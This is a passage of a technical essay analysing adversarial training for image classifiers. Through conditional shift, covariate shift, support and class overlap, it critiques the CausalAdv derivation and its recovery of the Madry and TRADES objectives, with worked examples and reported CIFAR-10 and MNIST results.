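| Input marginal, compared with clean data | – | no value in common | identical |
| Share labelled "night" at brightness 0.60 | 0 | no such images | 1 |

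Each attack flips every prediction, but the predicted-label marginal stays at 50/50 because the errors in the two directions cancel, so tracking only how often the network predicts each class would not reveal the attacks. The input marginal is also a poor guide, since it is identical to the clean marginal under the large attack but does not overlap with it under an imperceptible change of 0.01.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a similar case for a network's internal features. In domain adaptation, a model learns from labelled data in one setting, the source, and must then work in another, the target, for which it has no labels. In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2, and target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier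 that outputs 1 only between −1/2 and 3/2 is always right. If the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their marginals are then identical, but their labels are opposite at every point. Any classifier using these features is wrong at each point in exactly one of the two settings, so its two error rates add up to 1.

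*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a problem in which aligning features in this way does worse than random guessing, although plain training on the source would have worked. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives an example of two representations that both classify the source perfectly and align the marginals but differ in their error on the target, and which one is better cannot be determined from unlabelled target data.

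Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the combined error, and *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) has a related one. Both depend on class proportions differing between the two settings. An attack changes the images but not the class proportions, so both bounds are zero here and therefore uninformative. Adversarial training does have an advantage over domain adaptation if the original labels are still correct after the attack, because every attacked image comes from a known original whose label the training can reuse.

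The term "conditional shift" has two meanings in this literature. Here it means a change in P(Y|X), the label given the input, which *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) calls "concept shift". The abstract of Zhao and colleagues' paper uses it for a change in P(X|Y), the inputs given the label. Nearly every attack changes P(X|Y) because it alters the images.

### A swap between styles

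Averages can hide a reversal across styles too. Take two equally likely styles, such as indoor and outdoor lighting. On clean data, label 1 has a probability of 0.9 indoors and 0.1 outdoors, so its average probability is 0.5. Suppose that an attack swaps the two values:

| | Clean | Attacked | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Outdoor | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

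Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0.8 within each style but zero for the average. A network that predicted the label from the lighting alone would fall from 90% to 10% accuracy.

An objective that compares only averages over styles would miss this. Zhang and colleagues, in *CausalAdv*, therefore propose an objective with a separate style term:

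min_θ d(P(Y|X), P_θ(Y|X̃)) + λ · E_s d(P(Y|X,s), P_θ(Y|X̃,s))

Here d is a distance between distributions, s is a style and λ sets the weight of the style term.

The lighting example only partly supports the style term, because its averages run over all images, while P(Y|X) applies to one image at a time. If an image shows its style, P(Y|X) already differs between clean and attacked data, and the input term detects the swap. If the image does not show its style, the network cannot use it, and the expected loss on that image depends only on the average over styles. The style term would therefore add nothing to accuracy if the match were perfect at every image. Real training achieves only an approximate match from a finite sample, and penalizing differences within styles might improve the approximation, but this would have to be tested in experiments.

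### Covariate shift: the labelling rule stays fixed

Under covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used to label cartoons. It calls the assumption natural when the input causes the label, as when annotators label a photograph by what they see in it.

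*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes attacks as a form of covariate shift. If the defender knew the distribution of test inputs, including attacked ones, training on samples from it would be simple and optimal. Adversarial training approximates this, but the attacker can then search for new examples against the retrained model, so the defender's training data always lags behind the attacks. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) also attributes the success of attacks to covariate shift. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that common techniques against covariate shift in neural networks do not help. One likely reason is that the distribution of adversarial inputs, P_θ(X̃), changes whenever the defender changes the model parameters θ.

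The covariate-shift reading requires a correct label for every perturbed image, which clean data cannot supply. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that the distribution of the label given the input is determined only where data occur, and a photograph with added noise falls outside that region. The book therefore introduces a separate ground-truth function that labels every input, with an extra value for nonsensical ones. Under the covariate-shift reading, the attack changes the input but not this function.

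Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, also assume that the function f is constant within the budget, so that f(x + δ) = f(x) for every permitted change δ. A perturbed image then always keeps its label. For two classes they prove that

adversarial error ≤ clean error + d₁(P(X), P_θ(X̃))

where d₁ is twice the total variation distance between the input marginals. Zhao and colleagues' general bound has a third term, for the distance between the labelling rules in the two settings, and it vanishes when the rules are the same. With a fixed rule, then, bringing the input marginals together does limit the error. The guarantee is weak, however. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound has no content once d₁ reaches 1, and for the small attack on the day and night scenes d₁ is 2.

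The labelling function cannot be constant around every possible input. If it were, any image could be turned into any other in steps of size ε without changing the label, so all images would have the same label. It can be constant around the clean images if the classes are far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. They also prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member makes no errors under any attack of size r. On this evidence, perfect robust accuracy is possible in principle, and they attribute the shortfall to current training methods. They measured only the images in the datasets, and acknowledge that closer pairs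 could exist but be too rare to appear.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimates from human judgements that the original label no longer fits about 10% of AutoAttack images at 8/255. One example is a horse that people no longer recognised as a horse. The human study was small, and its images came from attacks on a highly robust network. Such attacks tend to fool people more easily. *DDAD* cites this study to justify its assumption, arguing that attacks *should* produce only images that keep their label, but the study found that some do not. The 10% estimate is compatible with Yang and colleagues' distances, because a picture can stop looking like a horse without coming close to any photograph of something else.

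### What to do with the doubtful labels

If the labelling function is constant within the budget, adversarial training already uses the right labels, and the remaining errors are failures of learning. Otherwise, some of the labels are wrong. The usual definition of adversarial error does not account for wrong labels. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), for example, counts a positive input as an error if any point within ε of it is classified as negative, whatever the correct label at that point.

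Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, count a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as a person, gives the same label before and after it. If the reference is the most accurate classifier possible, minimizing the sum of ordinary and adversarial error leads to a classifier as accurate as the reference. Under the usual definition of an adversarial perturbation, this result requires a margin condition: the most accurate classifier's label must not change within ε of an input, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. The toy problem behind TRADES violates this condition.

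Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, propose to correct the labels instead. They treat the labelling rule as a fixed function f that gives probabilities, which can change gradually as an image moves. A perturbed image x′ should then have the label probabilities f(x′), but training gives it the label drawn for x. For a single gradient step against f itself, they prove that the two sets of probabilities differ in total variation by at least

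(ε/2) · (1 − f(x)_y) · σ_m/L − (ε²/4) · σ_M

where f(x)_y is the probability of the assigned label, L limits the slope of f, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature nearby. If the clean image is unambiguous, f(x)_y is 1 and the expression is negative, so the theorem shows a mismatch only for images whose label was uncertain to begin with.

They use this mismatch to explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall after a certain point in training. Ordinary training on a fixed set of CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 16/255 also overfitted, while training with much larger random noise did not. As a remedy they mix the original label with the softened output of a network that has already had adversarial training, and tune the mixture on validation data. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, this had the following effect, in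 per cent:

| Labels used in training | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.35 | 41.42 |
| Softened by a fixed amount | 48.76 | 46.33 |
| Softened by a tuned amount | 49.05 | 48.80 |

Softer labels could help for other reasons, so the improvement does not prove that the original labels were wrong. The advantage of tuning is somewhat better evidence, because Dong and colleagues chose the amount of softening to fit the labels of attacked validation images rather than to maximise robust accuracy.

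### Conditional shift: the label travels with the image

*CausalAdv*, by contrast, uses an intervention that leaves the label Y unchanged, so P_θ(Y|X̃) gives the frequencies of the attacked images' original labels, regardless of what a person would now call the images. Under the large attack on the day and night scenes, every image at brightness 0.60 has the original label "night", so the conditional has reversed. On the covariate-shift reading, the correct label at 0.60 is still "day", and the attack has turned night scenes into day scenes.

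Zhang and colleagues claim that the conditional distribution changes drastically within a style, even though perturbations don't affect human decisions. As the coin example showed, this can happen when some images have uncertain labels, because an attack that uses the label can separate those images by label. If people are certain of every label and the attack doesn't change it, the clean and adversarial conditionals give the same label to any image that appears in both datasets.

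If the rule is fixed, the labels of clean and attacked images never conflict, and training on enough examples of both should teach the network the rule. If the conditional changes, the labels can conflict. For example, if a training set contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images at brightness 0.60, and half are labeled "day" and half "night", any prediction based on brightness alone is right only half the time, however many examples there are. The network would have to rely on other properties of the image whose relation to the label survives the attack, which the style term is meant to encourage.

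On CIFAR-10, such conflicts seem to be rare in the images themselves. An attack within the usual budget can move an image by at most 0.031, but the nearest training image with a different label is at least 0.212 away, so the attack cannot make the image match one from another class in the dataset. A conflict could still arise among the network's internal features, where images with very different pixels may lie close together, as in Zhao and colleagues' example.

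## Overlap between clean and adversarial inputs

Comparing P(Y|X) with P_θ(Y|X̃) at a given input makes sense only if that input can occur among both clean and attacked images. *CausalAdv* (Zhang et al.) assumes that X and X̃ have the same support (the same set of possible values), on the grounds that attackers may change an image only slightly. This assumption simplifies the argument considerably, but it does not follow from the limit on perturbations.

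### What a shared input allows

The conditional P(Y|x) has no value where P(x) is zero. At an input x that both distributions contain, both conditionals exist, and the network's output Q_θ(Y|x) can link them. If d is the total variation distance, the triangle inequality gives

d(P(Y|x), P_θ(Y|x)) ≤ d(P(Y|x), Q_θ(Y|x)) + d(Q_θ(Y|x), P_θ(Y|x))

Both distributions on the left are unknown. Each term on the right compares one of them with the network, and training can reduce that term by fitting the network to clean or attacked data.

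Adversarial training, however, pairs an image x with its own perturbed version x + e, which is a different input. Getting from one conditional to the other then takes three steps:

d(P(Y|x), P_θ(Y|x+e)) ≤ d(P(Y|x), Q_θ(Y|x)) + d(Q_θ(Y|x), Q_θ(Y|x+e)) + d(Q_θ(Y|x+e), P_θ(Y|x+e))

The middle term is the change in the network's output between the image and its perturbed version. Suppose label 1 has a probability of 0.9 among clean images at x and 0.2 among attacked images at x + e, and the network reproduces both probabilities exactly. The outer terms are then zero, and the middle term accounts for the entire 0.7 difference between the two conditionals.

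Zhang and colleagues' inequality has only the two outer terms, although it evaluates the network at X in one and at X̃ in the other. It therefore holds in general only when X and X̃ are equal. TRADES penalizes the middle term directly, using the KL divergence in place of d. By Pinsker's inequality, d is at most √(KL/2), so the middle term is small when the KL divergence is small.

Yang and colleagues estimated how fast the outputs of CIFAR-10 networks change near test images. For each image, they searched within a distance of 0.031 for the perturbation that changed the outputs most per unit of distance. The resulting rates averaged 425.7 for an ordinary network, 26.2 after adversarial training and 13.1 for TRADES with a heavy penalty. Robust accuracy under 10-step PGD was 0%, 43.5% and 48.6% respectively. However, networks with similar averages can differ in robust accuracy. A network trained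 with a penalty on the gradient of its loss averaged 28.5, close to the adversarially trained one, but its robust accuracy was only 21.3%.

### Where attacked inputs land

Every attacked input lies within the perturbation budget ε of a clean input, but it may itself be impossible as a clean input. Suppose the clean inputs are 0, with label 0, and 1, with label 1, and a classifier switches labels at 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can move the inputs to 0.3 and 0.7. Neither value occurs in the clean data, so P(Y|0.3) is undefined, and a network could label 0.3 as 1 while classifying every clean input correctly. The classifier that switches at 0.5, however, withstands every attack within the budget.

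In another example, the clean inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 above 0.5, and the attacker moves each input by 0.1 towards 0.5. The attacked inputs lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the supports differ slightly, but every attacked input is a possible clean input. Between 0.4 and 0.6, attacked inputs from the two classes are equally common at every value, so no classifier can get more than half of them right. These inputs make up 40% of the attacked data, so every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 20%.

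Overlap with the clean data is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. If every permitted change to a clean image produced another possible clean image, small changes would add up until the clean data filled the whole pixel space, and the classes would have to meet somewhere. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) assume in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that clean images fill the whole space, and they treat random noise as an image whose labels are all about equally likely.

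Researchers more often suppose that natural images lie near a low-dimensional surface in pixel space. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but changes of object, viewpoint and lighting produce only a small part of the possible combinations of those values. An attacker who can alter each value separately will usually move the image off that surface, just as a small push in a random direction usually moves a point off a sheet of paper. Researchers can also use statistical tests to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, which would be impossible if the two distributions were the same.

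Camera noise could satisfy the overlap assumption in principle, since every image would be possible if noise could give any pixel any value. But the probabilities of an image with and without an attack would still differ enormously. Suppose a camera photographs one scene repeatedly, adding to each value independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 8 (on the 255-point scale), and an attacker adds a fixed pattern of +8 and −8 to every photograph. At a typical attacked photograph, each value multiplies the ratio of attacked to clean probability by about e^0.5. Over 3,072 values, the ratio is about e^1536, or 10^667.

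### Density ratios and positivity

To draw conclusions about attacked data from clean data, one needs a limit on this ratio. Let r be the largest value of P_θ(x)/P(x), and let err(x) be the chance that the network's answer at x is wrong. If the labelling rule is fixed, err(x) is the same for clean and attacked inputs, and

adversarial error = Σ_x P_θ(x) · err(x) ≤ r · Σ_x P(x) · err(x) = r × clean error

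With r = 2, a clean error of 1% limits the adversarial error to 2%. With r = 50 the limit is 50%, and at r = 100 or above the bound rules out no error rate. An attack can reach this limit. For example, if a network errs on 1% of clean inputs and an attack moves half of all images onto those inputs, those inputs become 50 times as common and the error rises to 50%. Attacks search for such inputs, so the worst case is the relevant one.

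If the supports were shared and the labelling rule fixed, the bound would also give a minimum value of r for real networks. The standard network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a clean error of 5.22% and an adversarial error of 100%, so r would have to be at least 19. For Mądry and colleagues' network, with errors of 12.86% and 55.96%, it would have to be at least 4.4. The true ratio could be far larger or infinite.

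The same ratio matters when the triangle inequality is applied to distances averaged over inputs, as in training, rather than at a single input. Fitting clean data makes the average of d(P(Y|x), Q_θ(Y|x)) over clean inputs small. The average over attacked inputs may be up to r times larger, because the attack can produce inputs where the fit is poor more often. A low training loss on both datasets therefore limits the distance between the conditionals only if r is moderate.

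Causal inference has a condition of the same form, called positivity or overlap. To estimate a drug's effect from medical records, researchers compare treated and untreated patients with the same characteristics, so each kind of patient must have some chance of receiving the drug and some chance of not receiving it. If doctors never prescribe it to people over 80, the records contain no comparison for that group, and any estimate for them is an extrapolation. If doctors prescribe it to one in a thousand of them, the comparison depends on very few treated patients. Many analyses therefore require the chance of treatment to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

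The attack corresponds to the drug here. In an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, the share of attacked images at x is P_θ(x)/(P(x) + P_θ(x)). Shared support requires this share to be strictly between 0 and 1, but it can be arbitrarily close to either. Limiting the ratio r = P_θ(x)/P(x) to 50 keeps the share at or below 50/51, about 98%.

The analogy is imperfect because an attack changes the input at which the comparison is made, whereas a patient's age is fixed before treatment. Also, anyone can attack an image and keep both versions, but no patient both takes and does not take the drug. Adversarial training uses such pairs, so it can teach a network the right answer at inputs that never occur in clean data, without needing overlap. The overlap assumption matters for arguments that compare P(Y|x) and P_θ(Y|x) at the same input, or that infer accuracy under attack from clean accuracy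 alone.

### Overlap between the classes

An attack can also make the *classes* overlap, which is a separate problem that limits every classifier. If an attacker can turn a cat image and a horse image into the same image, any classifier will get at least one of them wrong. This is possible when the two original images are no more than 2ε apart, because the attacker can change each by up to ε.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate the resulting minimum error for two equally common classes. Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here, pairing an image from one class with an image from the other costs 0 if an attacker can make them coincide and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost of any pairing, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve under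 attack is

(1 − C)/2

If each class has four images and the attacker can merge only one pair, C is 3/4 and the minimum error is 1/8. In the example with inputs spread between 0 and 1, the attacker can merge 40% of each class with the other, so C is 0.6 and the minimum error is again 20%.

Bhagoji and colleagues also solve the case in which each class follows a normal distribution. Let feature i have a mean of +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, with μᵢ positive and independent noise of variance 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the minimum error is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds α, where

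α² = Σᵢ max(μᵢ − ε, 0)²

With one strong feature (μ = 1) and a hundred faint ones (μ = 0.1), α is 1.41 and the minimum error is 7.9% without an attack. An attack with a budget of 0.1 cancels the faint features and weakens the strong one, so α falls to 0.9 and the minimum error rises to 18.4%. No training method could bring the error below that minimum, even though the shared-support assumption holds here because normal distributions give every value a positive density.

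Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes, numbered 3 and 7, in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They marked which pairs were within 2ε of each other and computed the best matching. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the minimum error was almost always zero. The exception was a budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey.

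Under ℓ2 attacks, the minimum error becomes positive as the budget grows, but trained networks had higher error than this minimum, and the gap widened with the budget. Adversarial training stopped converging above a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet CIFAR-10 needed by far the largest budget before the bound reached chance level, so its two classes are better separated than those of the other two datasets. Class overlap therefore does not easily explain why training on CIFAR-10 failed at the smallest budget.

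The minimum error estimated from a sample of 4,000 images tends to be too low, because a classifier chosen to fit the sample does at least as well on it, on average, as the best classifier for the whole population. Other work studies the limit theoretically. For example, *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives explicit bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

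Yang and colleagues' measurements of class separation cover whole datasets. Besides CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they include SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image | Usual budget ε |
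|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

All these distances exceed 2ε, so an attacker cannot perturb both images in any measured pair into the same input. The figures exclude one SVHN image that appears twice with different labels and another that is very noisy, as well as three such duplicates (one labelled both "cat" and "dog") and two noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. No classifier can label both copies of a duplicate correctly, but there are too few duplicates to affect the error rate much.

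Two images can also be far apart in ℓ∞ distance because of a single pixel, even if they are otherwise similar. Ding and colleagues consider the ℓ∞ norm uninformative for comparing images, because the largest pixel difference between two images is nearly always close to 1, so they use ℓ2 distances instead. ℓ∞ distance is still the right measure for deciding whether an ℓ∞ attacker can merge two images.

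If the separation holds beyond these datasets, it causes a problem for *CausalAdv*. The clean and adversarial conditionals would already agree at every shared input, even when the network has a robust accuracy of zero, so the distance on the left of the first inequality would be zero before training starts. Reducing the terms on the right may still help by improving the network's fit, but it would not improve the agreement between the two data distributions.

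Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to poor generalization. When they trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test images, it reached 100.00% accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on them, so a network of ordinary design can represent a robust classifier for these images. When the test images were left out of training, adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of about 93% on training images but only 43.5% on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the robust test accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% and narrowed the gap between training and test from 42.7 to 26.5 points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

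### Changing the inputs without changing the task

Ding and colleagues changed the input distribution itself. They start from a theoretical example in which inputs with d values fill the unit cube evenly and the label is 1 if the first value exceeds 1/2. The perfect classifier makes no clean errors, and an ℓ∞ attacker can flip its answer only for inputs within ε of the boundary, which are a share 2ε of the total. They then rearrange the inputs with a reversible map so that the label is 1 if the sum of all values exceeds d/2. A perfect classifier still exists, but its adversarial error is now at least

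1 − 1/(4dε²)

For 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, the adversarial error rises from about 6% to at least 92%. The attacker can shift the sum by up to 96, six times its standard deviation of 16. Clean data fill the cube in both cases, so we cannot tell from shared support which of the two errors to expect.

Their experiments apply a similar idea to real images. "Saturation" pushes each CIFAR-10 pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

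x̂ = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)/2 + 1/2

At p = 2 the image stays the same, and at p = ∞ every value becomes 0 or 1. At p = 8, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.17, so light and dark pixels move apart while the attacker's budget remains 8/255. For MNIST they went in the opposite direction and smoothed the sharp edges of the digits. In each case they trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on images altered in the same way, with these results in per cent:

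| Images | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, p = ∞ | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| MNIST, values rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
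| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, strongest smoothing | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |

The CIFAR-10 attacks used only 10 steps of PGD, so stronger ones might lower those figures. Ding and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST images with pixels rounded to 0 or 1, and its error is provably at most 3.00% under any attack within 0.3. On the original digits, the same method could only limit error to 37.70%.

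The rows for p = ∞ and rounded MNIST closely resemble the earlier example with clean points at 0 and 1. Any small change to a rounded image gives some pixels values that no clean image has, so attacked and clean inputs do not overlap. Robust accuracy is still within a point of clean accuracy, perhaps because a network can undo most of the attack by rounding.

Ding and colleagues considered two explanations for the differences. The first is that saturated values lie at the edge of the permitted range, which leaves the attacker less room. But robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed when they let attacks go beyond the range. The second is that saturation increases the distance between classes, and this distance correlates with robustness. To test whether distance is sufficient, they rescaled several versions of MNIST to the same average ℓ2 distance between classes, 7.12. Robust accuracy still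 differed, at 91.3% on smoothed digits, 94.6% on the originals and 98.6% on rounded ones.

Robustness does not track the difficulty of the task. On Fashion-MNIST, standard training gave 92.7% clean accuracy, and adversarial training gave 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the images to outlines, clean accuracy fell to 88.3%, but robust accuracy rose to 86.6%.

The saturation results also bear on the claim that spurious dependence causes vulnerability. For any finite p the map is reversible, so a saturated image contains the same information as the original. Content, style and label are unchanged, and so is the dependence between style and label given the image. Yet robust accuracy rises from 43.2% to 79.4% between p = 2 and p = 16, so the dependence in the data cannot explain the increase. A network might rely less on style when it learns from saturated images, but the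 causal graph does not represent how the spacing of inputs affects learning.

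## Deriving adversarial training from distribution alignment

Zhang and colleagues propose an objective that adds two distances between the clean and adversarial conditionals, one overall and one within each style, with a weight λ on the second. It cannot be minimized directly because the conditionals and the style of each image are unknown. The derivation replaces both distances with losses that need only labelled images, and ordinary adversarial training is a special case of the resulting objective.

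### From a distance to a loss

Let d be the total variation distance. The triangle inequality splits the first term into two distances between data and network, at the cost of the overlap assumption. Pinsker's inequality then gives

d(P(Y|X), P_θ(Y|X̃)) ≤ √(K_adv/2) + √(K_clean/2)

where K_adv is the KL divergence of the network's output from the adversarial conditional, KL(P_θ(Y|X̃) ‖ Q_θ(Y|X̃)), and K_clean is the same quantity for clean data.

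Zhang and colleagues next replace each √(K/2) with K, arguing that the two differ little unless K is extremely large. This is wrong for small divergences. At K = 0.02, the square root is 0.1, five times as large as K. The two are equal only at K = 0 and K = 0.5, and between those values K is smaller, so it no longer bounds the distance from above.

A different argument justifies the step. Because (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), the right-hand side above is at most √(K_adv + K_clean). A small sum of divergences therefore still guarantees a small distance, but the bound is looser than the replacement suggests. For example, a sum of 0.04 guarantees a distance of at most 0.2.

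Replacing the square roots that the theory prescribes with plain divergences also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with both versions of the loss. Under PGD-20, robust accuracy was 51.92% with Mądry training, 52.98% with their method using square roots, and 54.44% with their method using plain divergences. More than half of the improvement over Mądry training under this attack thus depends on the replacement. Under C&W, the square roots did slightly better, with 52.72% compared to 52.51% for plain divergences.

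The divergences still contain the unknown conditionals. Averaged over clean inputs,

E[KL(P(Y|X) ‖ Q_θ(Y|X))] = E[−log Q_θ(Y|X)] − H(Y|X)

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy, which can be computed from images and labels alone. For clean data, the entropy H(Y|X) doesn't depend on θ, so it can be left out of training. The corresponding entropy for attacked data, H_θ(Y|X̃), depends on θ because the attack targets the network. In the coin example X = C + S, the label has an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits given the clean input. An FGSM attack on a classifier whose score rises with X leaks the label and reduces this uncertainty to zero. If the classifier's output doesn't depend on its input, the gradient is zero, so FGSM changes nothing and the 0.5 bits remain. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write the divergences as equal to the cross-entropies.

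The missing term is probably close to zero on CIFAR-10, where images of different classes lie too far apart for an attack to merge them. Where it is not zero, the cross-entropy is arguably the better objective. In the earlier example, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the attacker mixes the two classes between 0.4 and 0.6. A network that outputs one half throughout that range, and the right label elsewhere, matches the adversarial conditional exactly. Its divergence is therefore zero, although it gets 20% of the attacked inputs wrong. Its cross-entropy, the loss that people minimize in practice, is 0.28, which does reflect these errors.

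Zhang and colleagues also argue that minimizing K_adv moves the adversarial distribution towards the network's own, because both depend on θ. In practice this effect is indirect, because each update holds the attacked images fixed while it computes the gradient. As Tian and Mao (2023) point out in *On Robust Overfitting*, each update is therefore an ordinary training step on data from the current attacked distribution. That distribution shifts afterwards as a side effect.

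### Recovering the Mądry and TRADES objectives

The same replacements in the style term give the full loss, averaged over clean pairs (X, Y):

CE(h(X + E_adv), Y) + γ · CE(h(X), Y) + λ · [CE(g(ŝ(X + E_adv)), Y) + β · CE(g(ŝ(X)), Y)]

CE is cross-entropy, h is the network's usual classifier, and g is a second classifier that predicts the label from an estimate ŝ of the style. The weights γ and β control how much the clean images count.

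With λ = 0 and γ = 0, only the first term remains, which is the Mądry objective. Setting γ to zero removes the term that measures the fit to clean data, but the first term still controls both halves of the bound if the attack finds the worst case. This is because the attacker may leave an image unchanged, so the loss on clean images cannot exceed the loss on attacked ones. The distance between the conditionals is then at most the square root of twice the Mądry loss, though this is not guaranteed when the attack is weak.

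TRADES needs an extra substitution. Zhang and colleagues replace the true label in the first term with the network's own prediction on the clean image, and keep γ above zero. They justify this by experience with networks that are too small to fit hard labels, not by the alignment objective. The first term becomes

CE(Q_θ(Y|x), Q_θ(Y|x̃)) = KL(Q_θ(Y|x) ‖ Q_θ(Y|x̃)) + H(Q_θ(Y|x))

Dividing the whole loss by γ gives TRADES with a penalty weight of 1/γ, plus the entropy of the clean prediction at the same weight. For a clean prediction with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this entropy is 0.33 even if the attack changes nothing. At a weight of 6, it adds 1.95 to a clean cross-entropy of 0.11, so the loss pushes the network towards more confident predictions than TRADES would.

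The three-step inequality for an image and its perturbed version leads to TRADES more naturally, because its first two terms correspond to the two parts of the TRADES loss.

Both recoveries use the causal graph only to define the attacked data. They set λ to zero, which removes the style term, and then rely on the triangle inequality, Pinsker's inequality and the original labels. The same derivation would fit any method that trains on attacked images with their original labels, so the case for causality in CausalAdv has to come from the style term. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer made a similar complaint about an earlier causal defence, *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), calling its causal aspect "somewhat decorative".

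### How the method represents style

The style term asks for an average over all styles, of which there are infinitely many, and for a representation of style that nobody has labelled. Zhang and colleagues build a substitute from the network itself:

1. The network turns an image into a vector of features, r(X).
2. A matrix W_c turns the features into one score per class. These scores, ĉ = W_c r(X), serve as the estimate of content.
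3. A second matrix W_s picks out the directions orthogonal to those that W_c uses. The result, μ = W_s r(X), is the centre of the style estimate.
4. Random normal noise stands in for the variety of styles: ŝ = μ + σn.
5. The classifier g predicts the label from ŝ, on clean and attacked images alike. It influences h only through the features that the two share.

Style here means whatever the main classifier does not use. Content and style are independent in the causal graph, so step 3 is meant to make their estimates independent too. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works if the features follow a normal distribution with covariance M and orthogonality is defined with respect to M, so that W_s M W_cᵀ = 0.

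The proof needs more than ordinary right angles, because features at right angles can still be correlated. Suppose two features each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the label score uses only the first. The second feature is at right angles to the label score but strongly correlated with it. The proof requires the second feature minus 0.8 times the first. This combination is uncorrelated with the label score, but it is guaranteed to be independent of it only if the features are jointly normal, and a trained network's features tend to form one cluster per class instead.

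A more serious problem is that the independence requirement conflicts with the loss. If ĉ predicts the label well and ŝ is independent of ĉ, then ŝ can contain almost no information about the label, and g can do little better than guess. Yet training adjusts the shared features to help g predict the label. To the extent that g succeeds, ŝ contains information about the label, which the paper defines as content. Zhang and colleagues describe ŝ as a combined representation of image and style, which would allow it to contain such information, but then "style" is no longer an accurate name for what g uses.

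Noise normally requires many random samples per image. For a linear g, with one weight vector w_j per class, a formula makes sampling unnecessary:

E[CE(g(ŝ), y)] ≤ log Σ_j exp((w_j − w_y)·μ + (σ²/2)‖w_j − w_y‖²)

Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound on the average loss by moving the average inside the logarithm, where the average of the exponential of a normal variable has an exact expression. For example, with two classes, a correct score that leads by 2, weight vectors a distance of 2 apart and σ = 0.5, the loss without noise is 0.13, the true average with noise is about 0.18 and the bound is 0.20. In the bound, the noise becomes a penalty on the distance between weight vectors. This resembles the ε‖w‖₁ penalty that an ℓ∞ attack imposes on a linear classifier, so the term acts at least partly as a plain margin penalty.

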